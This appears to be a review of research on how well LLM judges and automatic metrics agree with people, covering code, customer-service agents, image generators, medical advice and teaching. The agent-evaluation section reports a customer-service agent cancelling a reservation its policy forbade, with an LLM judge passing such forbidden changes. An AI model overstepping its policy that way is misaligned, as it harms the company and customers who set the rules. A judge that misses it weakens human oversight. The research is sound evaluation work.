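In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked which qualities of code cause such disagreements. Their method, TRACE, uses choices that developers made while working. In one setting, a developer picks between two automatic completions of a line or block. In another, the developer selects code, asks for a change and picks one of two edits. In the third, the developer asks a chatbot a programming question. The table shows how often the best of 13 judges predicted the developer's choice.

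| Setting | Best judge, consistent verdicts only | Best judge, all pairs | Majority of human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68% | 61% | 83% |
| Edits | 56% | 47% | 67% |
| Chat | 67% | 58% | 70% |

The first column leaves out pairs on which the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, while the second appears to count them as wrong. Atla Selene 1, a model trained specifically for judging, scored 67% in chat by the first measure but only 24% by the second, which implies that it gave a consistent verdict on only about 36% of pairs. The human figures come from just 30 pairs per setting, but they suggest that other people can't always predict which edit a developer will want.

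To explain the judges' choices, Mittal and colleagues had an LLM list the ways in which the paired answers differed, such as clarity or error handling, and added criteria that people had written. An LLM then marked which answer was better on each quality. From these marks, they fitted one formula to predict the developers' choices and another for each judge:

P(first answer chosen) = logistic(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …)

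Here s is 1 if the first answer is better on a quality, −1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equal, and β is the weight of that quality. If clarity has a weight of 0.8 for developers and 0.2 for a judge, developers will choose the clearer of two otherwise equal answers 69% of the time, and the judge 55%.

| Setting | Judges gave more weight to | Judges gave less weight to |
|---|---|---|
| Completions | Whether the code does what it should | Clear, explicit code |
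| Edits | – | Clear, explicit code |
| Chat | Explanations of the code | Detail specific to the developer's problem |

In one example, two completions began a function that analyses share prices. One wrote out the starting case, and the other left it implicit. The developer chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the shorter one. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones, so the judges' bias towards length in general chatbot answers also affects how they judge answers about code.

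Across the three settings, eight qualities showed a statistically significant difference between judges and developers. But an LLM marked the qualities, and it may assess clarity differently than a developer would. The weights are therefore better evidence that judges and developers differ than of exactly how they differ.

### When a judge seems to beat people

Some studies of software tasks report that LLM judges agree with human ratings as well as people do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the best judges from three of these studies. The first study covered 1,163 summaries of what a piece of code does, with three human raters for each. The second covered 400 commit messages, the notes developers write to record what they changed and why, with six raters. The third covered the readability of 124 short pieces of Java code, with nine raters.

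Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with the median of the human ratings, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with one another. This gives the judge a steadier standard than the raters get, because a median varies less than one person's ratings. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others. They call this version of the human ceiling the matched human baseline. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

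| Task | Raters with one another | One rater and the median of the rest | Judge and the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Java: right content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summaries, Python: right content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

When judging code readability, Mistral Large seems better than people when compared with the first column but worse when compared with the second. The sample has only 124 pieces of code, so this shortfall could be due to chance. GPT-4 shows the same pattern when judging the reasons in commit messages, though it comes very close to the human level.

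A judge can also seem to beat people on disputed items just because a researcher chose those items by the people's disagreement. Suppose two people mark programs as pass or fail, and the researcher keeps only the programs on which they disagree. Their agreement on those programs is zero by definition. A third rater, even one who tosses a coin, must agree with exactly one of them each time, so that rater's average agreement with the two is 50%.

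When all three raters gave a code summary different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The human baseline was about zero, and GPT-4-turbo led it by 0.43 in both languages. Next, He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, using the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The person had a similar lead, of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on those same summaries, so it had shown no special ability to settle disputes.

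On disputed commit messages, GPT-4's alpha for the reasons was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters. Its lead was no longer statistically significant against the matched baseline of 0.57. When one half of the panel chose the disputed messages and the other half supplied the ratings, the lead fell to 0.03. GPT-4 may be about as good as a person at this task, but it isn't clearly better.

Newer models were not consistently better judges. He and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all three tasks, and each beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. In judging how a commit message describes what changed, Opus 4.8 scored 0.54 against GPT-4's 0.41, but in judging how it explains why, Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 against GPT-4's 0.75. All three newer models scored below 0.20 on readability. Two systems in which several LLM agents judge together also had mixed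 results, though both matched the human baseline on readability.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the newer models. The original studies had tested several judges on the same ratings and picked the best, and the newer models used prompts that had worked well for the old ones. Strictness alone could also explain some of the low alphas. But a developer who simply replaces an old judge with a newer model would face the same problems.

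### Agents that act and judges that read

Many office tasks have no code to test, but an agent's actions leave a record. The benchmark tau2-bench simulates customers who contact an airline or a shop. The agent talks to the customer and can look up and change records, but must follow a written policy. The benchmark then checks the final database and the required actions against an answer key. A real company has no such key, so it may ask an LLM judge to read the conversation and decide whether the agent handled it correctly.

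*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two methods on 2,160 conversations with agents that used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 |
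| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 |

The judge was hardly more useful than one that passed everything, which would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time. The actual judge's Cohen's kappa with the benchmark is about 0.07.

The benchmark could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. Their labels for whether the agent had handled the task correctly agreed with the benchmark 82% of the time and with the judge 58% of the time, after weighting to represent all 2,160 conversations.

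The judge's worst failures involved forbidden changes. In one case, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The two annotators confirmed 11 such cases. In the main experiment, the judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. Im had shortened long conversations for that experiment, but the judge still passed 10 when given the full text.

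The table shows results with the full text. Its simple rule uses no AI and passes a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when the task didn't.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 10 | 1 |
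| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 62% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, did much better than the other models. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the correct conversations. The policy made it stricter but not much better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

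The simple rule was bound to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted only changes the agent made that the task didn't call for, which are what the rule detects. The rule's overall agreement with people is fairer evidence, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on that measure could be due to chance. The rule also can't detect whether a change was the right one. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the data.

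Im suggests that companies could apply the rule by stating in advance which types of request call for a change. That may be hard, because whether an airline should cancel a flight depends on the ticket as well as the request. When judging whether the agent had followed the policy, no evaluator in the main experiment did better than assuming that it always had. The human annotators also found this difficult, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after discussing their criteria.

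An evaluator can also fail because it is missing information. Im tried having an LLM check each change before the agent made it. In one case, the LLM rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status, which was at character 950 of a record that the software had cut off at character 800.

### An old judge for a new agent

Companies often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. Keeping the same judge seems to make this fair, but only if it makes the same kinds of error on both versions. If an agent solves a share p of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share a of its good patches and a share b of its bad ones, the judged success rate is

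a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose the new version is slightly worse but its failed patches look more convincing.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks really solved (p) | 60% | 58% |
| Good patches accepted (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Bad patches accepted (b) | 30% | 40% |
| Judged success rate | 66% | 69% |

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) looked for signs that an LLM judge would favour the worse version of a coding agent. Li used three judges on 35 public sets of results from SWE-bench Verified, taking the tests as the standard. The judges accepted more failed patches as the agents became more capable, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. The same happened across eight versions of another coding agent. In eight of 60 comparisons between versions, a judge's results alone would have confirmed an improvement that the tests couldn't establish.

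Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In the example above, this correction would give the new version (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 65%, compared with 60% for the old one. The new version's apparent lead would grow from 3 points to 5, although it is really 2 points worse.

The tests are imperfect, so some of the failed patches that judges accepted may have been good ones that met an overly strict test. Stronger agents might well write more of those. People would have to review the patches to find out how often this happened, as the maintainers did for METR.

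## Generated images: scores that drift away from human judgement as models improve

Image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture, have improved quickly since 2022, while the automatic evaluators that score them often stay the same for years. GenEval, a popular test from 2023, matched human judgements on 83% of images when it was new. By 2025, it scored one leading generator almost 18 points lower than people did. The two older standard scores had major limitations from the start, because one ignores the prompt and the other mostly ignores word order.

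### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort photos into 1,000 categories, converts each image into 2,048 numbers called features. FID treats the features of each set as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are:

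FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2))

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated images' features, m_w and C_w are those of the real images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. For a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², where s and s_w are the standard deviations for the generated and real images. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

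Two very different sets of images can have the same mean and spread. Suppose the feature measures brightness, and half the real photos are night scenes with a value of 3 and half are day scenes with a value of 7. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Now suppose three-quarters of a generator's images have a value of 5, an eighth have a value of 1 and an eighth have a value of 9. The mean and standard deviation are the same, so the FID is zero, although none of the generated images has the same brightness as any real photo. *FLD+* (2024) describes a similar failure with a mixture of four Gaussians.

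FID can't score a single image or measure whether an image fits its prompt. Heusel and colleagues tested it by damaging face photos with blur, noise, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily with the damage. That doesn't show that FID can rank two good generators, whose mistakes look nothing like these distortions.

### CLIPScore

CLIPScore measures how well an image and a text fit together. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, which turns an image and a text into two lists of 512 numbers, v and c. CLIP's training made these vectors point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

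CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine rarely exceeded 0.4 in practice, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of about 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions of photographs, and it did that well. Its scores correlated with one set of expert ratings at a Kendall's τ of 0.51, against 0.31 for BLEU, even though only BLEU used human captions for comparison. When two captions differed only in one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", CLIPScore scored the correct one higher 87% of the time. Developers of image generators then used it to score images against a fixed text.

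The meaning of a prompt often depends on how its words relate to one another, but CLIP largely treats a text as a bag of words. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, give the example of "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". They tested evaluators on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in different orders. An evaluator earns a point for an item only if it scores both correct image-caption pairs higher than both wrong ones.

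| Evaluator | Winoground items right |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 16.7% |
| ImageReward | 12.8% |
| CLIPScore | 7.8% |
| PickScore | 6.8% |
| HPSv2 | 4.0% |

An evaluator can score below chance because it earns no points if it always gives the same caption the higher score, whichever image comes with it. The other three evaluators in the table were trained on people's choices between images, which evidently didn't make them sensitive to word order.

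### Over 1,000 people try to spot the fakes

By 2023 there were several signs that FID rankings differed from people's. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that the generator CogView2 had the best FID, while people ranked it third for realism and put Stable Diffusion first. *SDXL* (2023) reports that a new version of Stable Diffusion had a worse FID than two older ones, although people clearly preferred its images.

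Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested this on a much larger scale. They used 41 generators, each trained on one of four image collections: CIFAR10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles), ImageNet (varied photos), faces, and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses in total. The researchers measured the human error rate, which is the share of images participants got wrong. A generator whose images people can't tell from real photos would have a rate of about 50%.

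Stein and colleagues compared these results with 17 metrics. Outside CIFAR10, no common metric that used Inception's features correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, fooled people most often on three of the four collections. On the fourth, faces, they tied with other designs. Yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

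FID's main fault was in its features rather than its distance formula. In pictures of people, the features that most affected FID usually came from outside the face, and in pictures of bedrooms they came from a single object. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied image collection without category labels, the same formula agreed with people much better. They used these human results to help choose DINOv2 from eight alternatives, so its agreement with people could be somewhat lower on new generators.

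A lack of variety doesn't explain the diffusion models' poor FID scores. FID also rewards variety, which people can't judge from one image at a time, but on ImageNet most diffusion models came closer to the variety of real photos than GigaGAN, a GAN with a better FID. Stein and colleagues also found that people weren't mistaking unusual photos for fakes, and found no clear evidence of exact copying from the three larger collections.

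Variety did matter in one case. A diffusion model set to follow its category labels more strictly fooled people more often, but its images were more uniform, a real fault that the human test could not detect. The DINOv2 version of the metric ranked the model lower for this.

### Scorers trained on people's choices

Several teams instead trained reward models on people's choices between images. *ImageReward* (2023) used 136,892 pairs ranked by trained annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) trained its scorer, PickScore, on choices from a web app where users typed a prompt and picked one of two images, after which a new image replaced the one they rejected. A third scorer, HPSv2, was trained on 798,000 choices.

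In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) compared these scorers with their own newer one on choices held back from training. The table gives the share of choices each scorer predicted correctly; guessing would get 50%. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between each scorer's ranking of image generators and people's ranking.

| Scorer | ImageReward's test | PickScore's test | HPSv2's test | HPSv3's test | Ranking generators |
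|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% | 0.76 |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 0.94 |

HPSv2 predicted 83.3% of human choices in its own test set but only 65.3% in the newest test set. Noisier human choices probably don't explain the drop, because people agreed with one another more on the newest set. That set has images from newer generators, but it also adds real photographs, so the drop isn't due only to progress in image generation. HPSv3 has an advantage on the newest set because it was trained on the same kind of data.

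The aesthetic predictor rates an image's attractiveness without using the prompt, yet it predicted more of HPSv2's test choices than ImageReward did and ranked generators about as well. Many of the choices in these collections therefore seem to depend on attractiveness, which fits the scorers' poor results on Winoground. Steering a generator with such a scorer can lead to over-optimisation. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select images over several rounds, the colours became oversaturated.

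Researchers still use the 2023 scorers. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026), a paper on faster image generation, uses all three.

### GenEval's growing gap

*GenEval* (2023) tests whether generators can follow 553 simple prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions. An object detector trained on everyday photos finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a formula works out their positions from the boxes the detector draws around them. One of the method's known weaknesses is that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

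*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the test with eight generators released since 2022. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. The study collected 23,226 judgements, including those on extra images made from longer, rewritten prompts. The table shows the share of images made from the original prompts that passed. Its last column is calculated, as explained below.

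| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, if it always made 17% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 65% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 75% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 78% |

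GenEval put 25 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people did, but it ranked Gemini third when people ranked it first. An error of 17.7 points is serious because papers that use GenEval often report improvements of only two or three points. The error also hid that the test had become too easy. With rewritten prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table.

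GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images, while people failed 6.9%, so by human judgement GenEval was wrong about at least 72% of the images it failed. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts better, found a similar problem with its own images. Of the 227 images that GenEval had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct, though no people checked those verdicts.

### Two causes of drift

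Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to new generators producing images unlike those the evaluator was checked on, while the evaluator itself stays fixed. GenEval's 83% agreement was measured on images from the generators of its time and images found on the web. It doesn't show how accurate the object detector is on the styles and unusual angles of newer images. The same may have happened to learned metrics when they score strong translation systems.

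But an average score can also drift when the evaluator is as accurate on single images as it ever was. Suppose GenEval wrongly fails 17% of good images and wrongly passes 17% of bad ones, which gives 83% agreement with people on any generator. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, GenEval's score will be

0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, h is 42.5% and the expected score is 45%, because the evaluator wrongly passes about as many images as it wrongly fails. For Gemini, h is 93.1% but the expected score is 78%, because Gemini makes too few bad images for wrong passes to offset the wrong failures.

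This calculation comes within four points of all eight actual scores, as the table's last column shows. GenEval may therefore have become little or no worse at judging single images, since the improvement in generators would have been enough to make its averages misleading.

A second experiment by Kamath and colleagues is stronger evidence that evaluators get worse on newer images. It used VQAScore, an evaluator that Lin and colleagues had introduced. VQAScore asks a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) "Does this figure show [the prompt]?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. VQAScore got 46% on Winoground, according to *GenAI-Bench* (2024).

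Kamath and colleagues measured how often a good image scored higher than a bad one, which doesn't depend on how many good images a generator makes. They tested three judge models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each did well on image generators older than itself and increasingly badly on newer ones. The judges started to decline at different generators. If the cause were only that newer generators make subtler mistakes, all three would probably have started to decline at the same one. The results for the oldest generator are rough, since people found only 2.5% of its images fully correct.

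### Checking one detail at a time

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2, and a new evaluator for it, Soft-TIFA. Each of the 800 prompts has between three and ten parts. The five parts of "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" are the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. Soft-TIFA uses a vision-language model to answer a question about each part, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. If these are 0.95 for four parts and 0.10 for the number, the ordinary average is 0.78 but the geometric mean is 0.61, so one clear mistake lowers the score more.

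Soft-TIFA scored a good image above a bad one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same model. Its agreement with human judgement also declined less on newer generators, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about an unfamiliar kind of image. Kamath and colleagues warn that its scores may still drift eventually.

Soft-TIFA overstated the success rates of all eight generators. Its average score for Gemini was 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of Gemini's images fully correct. It is more reliable for ranking generators, and put 26 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the human judges did.

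### Image and video judges in 2026

Developers have begun to treat the old tests with caution. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of image generators, gives its GenEval results "for reference only" because GenEval scores differ from human preferences. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores some of its images with two vision-language models from different developers.

Vision-language judges also have trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that developers tune most of these judges for a single task. Training one judge on several tasks improved its agreement with people and also helped on tasks outside its training. Improving the judge's instructions by trial and error takes fewer resources than training, but Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt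 Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that these models can process only a few example images at once.

Lin and colleagues scored videos by averaging VQAScore over the frames, and this matched human judgements better than CLIPScore did. But an average ignores the order of the frames, so a video of a glass falling would get the same score if it ran backwards. More recent work, such as *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026), looks at how vision-language models judge the physics in videos.

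The direct way to detect drift is to have people label some of the new images. *DefaultShift* (2026) did this for an evaluator that identifies colours and backgrounds, using 300 images from a standard generator and two accelerated ones. Where the colour was clear, the evaluator matched the majority of three annotators on 93.3% of the standard images and on 89.5% and 90.7% of the accelerated ones. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error for the larger one includes a drop of up to 12 points, so ruling out a smaller drift would take many more labels.

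## Medicine, counselling and teaching: judging answers that need an expert

It may take a dietitian to notice that a meal plan is unsafe for someone with diabetes. In a 2024 study of advice on diet and mental health, an LLM judge agreed with lay users on 80% of comparisons but with experts on only 60% to 64%. LLM judges agree with experts more often when they can check answers against a correct answer or written criteria. These aids help most when the judge lacks a fact, and least when the experts disagree with one another.

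### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field, recruited online, also chose between the answers.

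| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge acting as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |

Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 requests with one verdict per request. If so, telling the judge to act as an expert changed its agreement with the experts by one request in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between experts and lay users, but pooled over both fields, the judge agreed with experts on 31 of 50 requests and with lay users on 40 of 50, which is only borderline evidence of a difference.

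The experts and the judge also answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was more accurate. The table shows how often they agreed.

| Question about | Dietetics | Mental health | Dietetics, judge as expert | Mental health, judge as expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 55% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
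| Educational value | 55% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% | 44% | 67% |

Each field has 50 of these questions spread over five categories, so each figure covers only about ten verdicts. Even the fall from 70% to 40% on clarity is a difference of about three verdicts.

The experts' explanations are more informative. One dietitian objected that an answer failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Another psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

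The judge often missed such harms. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers, and it tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. But it agreed with the experts that answers should refer people to a professional.

Some of these failures may come from missing knowledge, but GPT-4 could also have had information about the risks of a ketogenic diet and not used it. The objection to diagnosing from vague symptoms is a professional standard that wasn't in the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to act as an expert helped little, perhaps because the instruction didn't specify what experts look for.

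Szymanski and colleagues suggest that LLMs agree more with lay users than with experts because developers train them mostly on lay people's preferences. The study didn't test this explanation, and the pattern isn't general, since Haldar and colleagues found that LLM judges of news summaries were mostly closer to experts than to crowdworkers.

### Checking HealthBench's grader against physicians

The obvious remedy is to write the standards down. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, scores chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. GPT-4.1 checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

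OpenAI checked this grader against physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 of these verdicts, "met" or "not met", on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion.

The measure of agreement was macro-F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses the same measure, gives the formula for each verdict:

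F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of cases where both the grader and the physician chose it, FP the number where only the grader did, and FN the number where only the physician did. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match them 77% of the time. Two physicians agreed with each other only slightly more often, in about 77.5% of cases. Macro-F1 clearly separates the physicians from such a grader. The figures for physicians and Gemma 4 come from *MeditronFO* (2026), which tested a newer grader on the same data.

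| Grader | Macro-F1 against physicians' verdicts |
|---|---|
| Always answers "met" (calculated) | 0.44 |
| One physician against the others | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |

Agreement among the physicians varied by theme, from 0.57 to 0.73. The graders' small lead isn't consistent. On 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) rechecked for a Japanese version of the benchmark, the graders scored about 0.67, below the physicians' agreement of 0.73.

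Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits how high any grader can score. The limit depends on the kind of disagreement. If 45% of cases are toss-ups and physicians always agree on the rest, they will disagree on 22.5% of cases, and no grader can expect to match more than 77.5% of verdicts. If each physician instead errs at random on 13% of all cases, they will disagree about as often, but a perfect grader would match 87% of verdicts. It isn't possible to tell from the data which is closer to the truth, because 94% of cases had verdicts from only two physicians.

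Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The labels that another group of physicians had given the conversations are a better clue.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
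| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing details or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agree fairly well on how to respond when medicine has no firm answer, but not when they have to guess at the patient's situation. Adding the missing details might therefore prevent some disagreements, though the labels for these two kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation. The details also can't always be added, because some criteria test whether a chatbot asks for them, and physicians disagreed about those criteria more than any others (30%).

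### One subject, three kinds of work

Comparisons between fields mix many differences together. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, stayed within physics and varied the kind of work being marked. They use "criterion-referenceability" to mean how far markers can state what earns marks and apply it consistently.

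Five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to physics questions and sets of five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Three of the models also marked graphs from programming exercises. The table compares the models' average mark with human marks, except for graphs, where it gives the range across the three models. Errors are given as fractions of the available marks.

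| Work, and what the models received | Spearman correlation with human marks | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution | 0.70 | 22% |
| School and textbook questions, no solution | 0.85 | 13% |
| The same questions, correct solution | 0.88 | 8% |
| The same questions, false solution | 0.77 | 32% |
| Essays, no guidance | 0.09 | 13% |
| Essays, mark scheme | −0.04 | 13% |
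| Essays, mark scheme and marked examples | 0.03 | 3% |
| Graphs, general 0–5 scale | 0.84 to 0.91 | 6% to 10% |

The models' average error on essays was smallest when they saw marked examples, but they then ranked the essays no better than chance. The examples taught them which marks are usual without teaching them to recognise good essays. By a rough calculation, giving every set of essays the average mark, 66 out of 100, would have produced an error of only about 2 marks, compared with the models' 3.2, because the human marks were so tightly bunched.

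The human markers didn't agree on a ranking either. The average correlation between pairs of the five markers was 0.05, so even a perfect predictor would have had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of all five. With only 55 sets of essays, the margins of error are too wide to show how far the models fell short of that.

Clear criteria may not fully explain the contrast with graphs. Human marks for the graphs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 6 for the essays, and work that varies more in quality is easier to rank. Also, the answers to the physics questions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than students. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, which describes the judges' validity only as "strongly task-dependent".

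Disagreement among the models helped identify marking errors only where a question had one right answer. On school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error, so a teacher could re-mark just those. On graphs, choosing answers to re-mark this way was no better than choosing them at random.

### Criteria for language teaching

Open-ended work can also have explicit criteria. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a language-teaching benchmark from Oxford University Press and the University of Oxford, has criteria for about 1,000 tasks. In one, a learner asks why they panic when they have to speak English. An answer earns 8 points for explaining the anxiety, 7 for offering ways to manage it and 7 for showing empathy, among other things, and loses 10 if it is culturally insensitive.

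To choose a judge, Edgell and colleagues used 48 tasks for which teachers and other practitioners had marked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers as passing or failing each criterion. They tested three LLMs as judges, with and without an expert's reference answer. In a third version, the judge saw the reference answer and three worked examples, and had to write a critique before giving its verdict. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge's verdicts and the practitioners' majority.

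| Judge | Reference answer | No reference answer | Reference answer, critique and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The reference answer helped every judge a little. The critique and examples, which Edgell and colleagues tested only together, did more harm than the reference answer did good. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6, partly because its verdicts never changed when it repeated a small test. Its kappa is listed as 0.746 in the main text, but the detailed results list that figure for DeepSeek.

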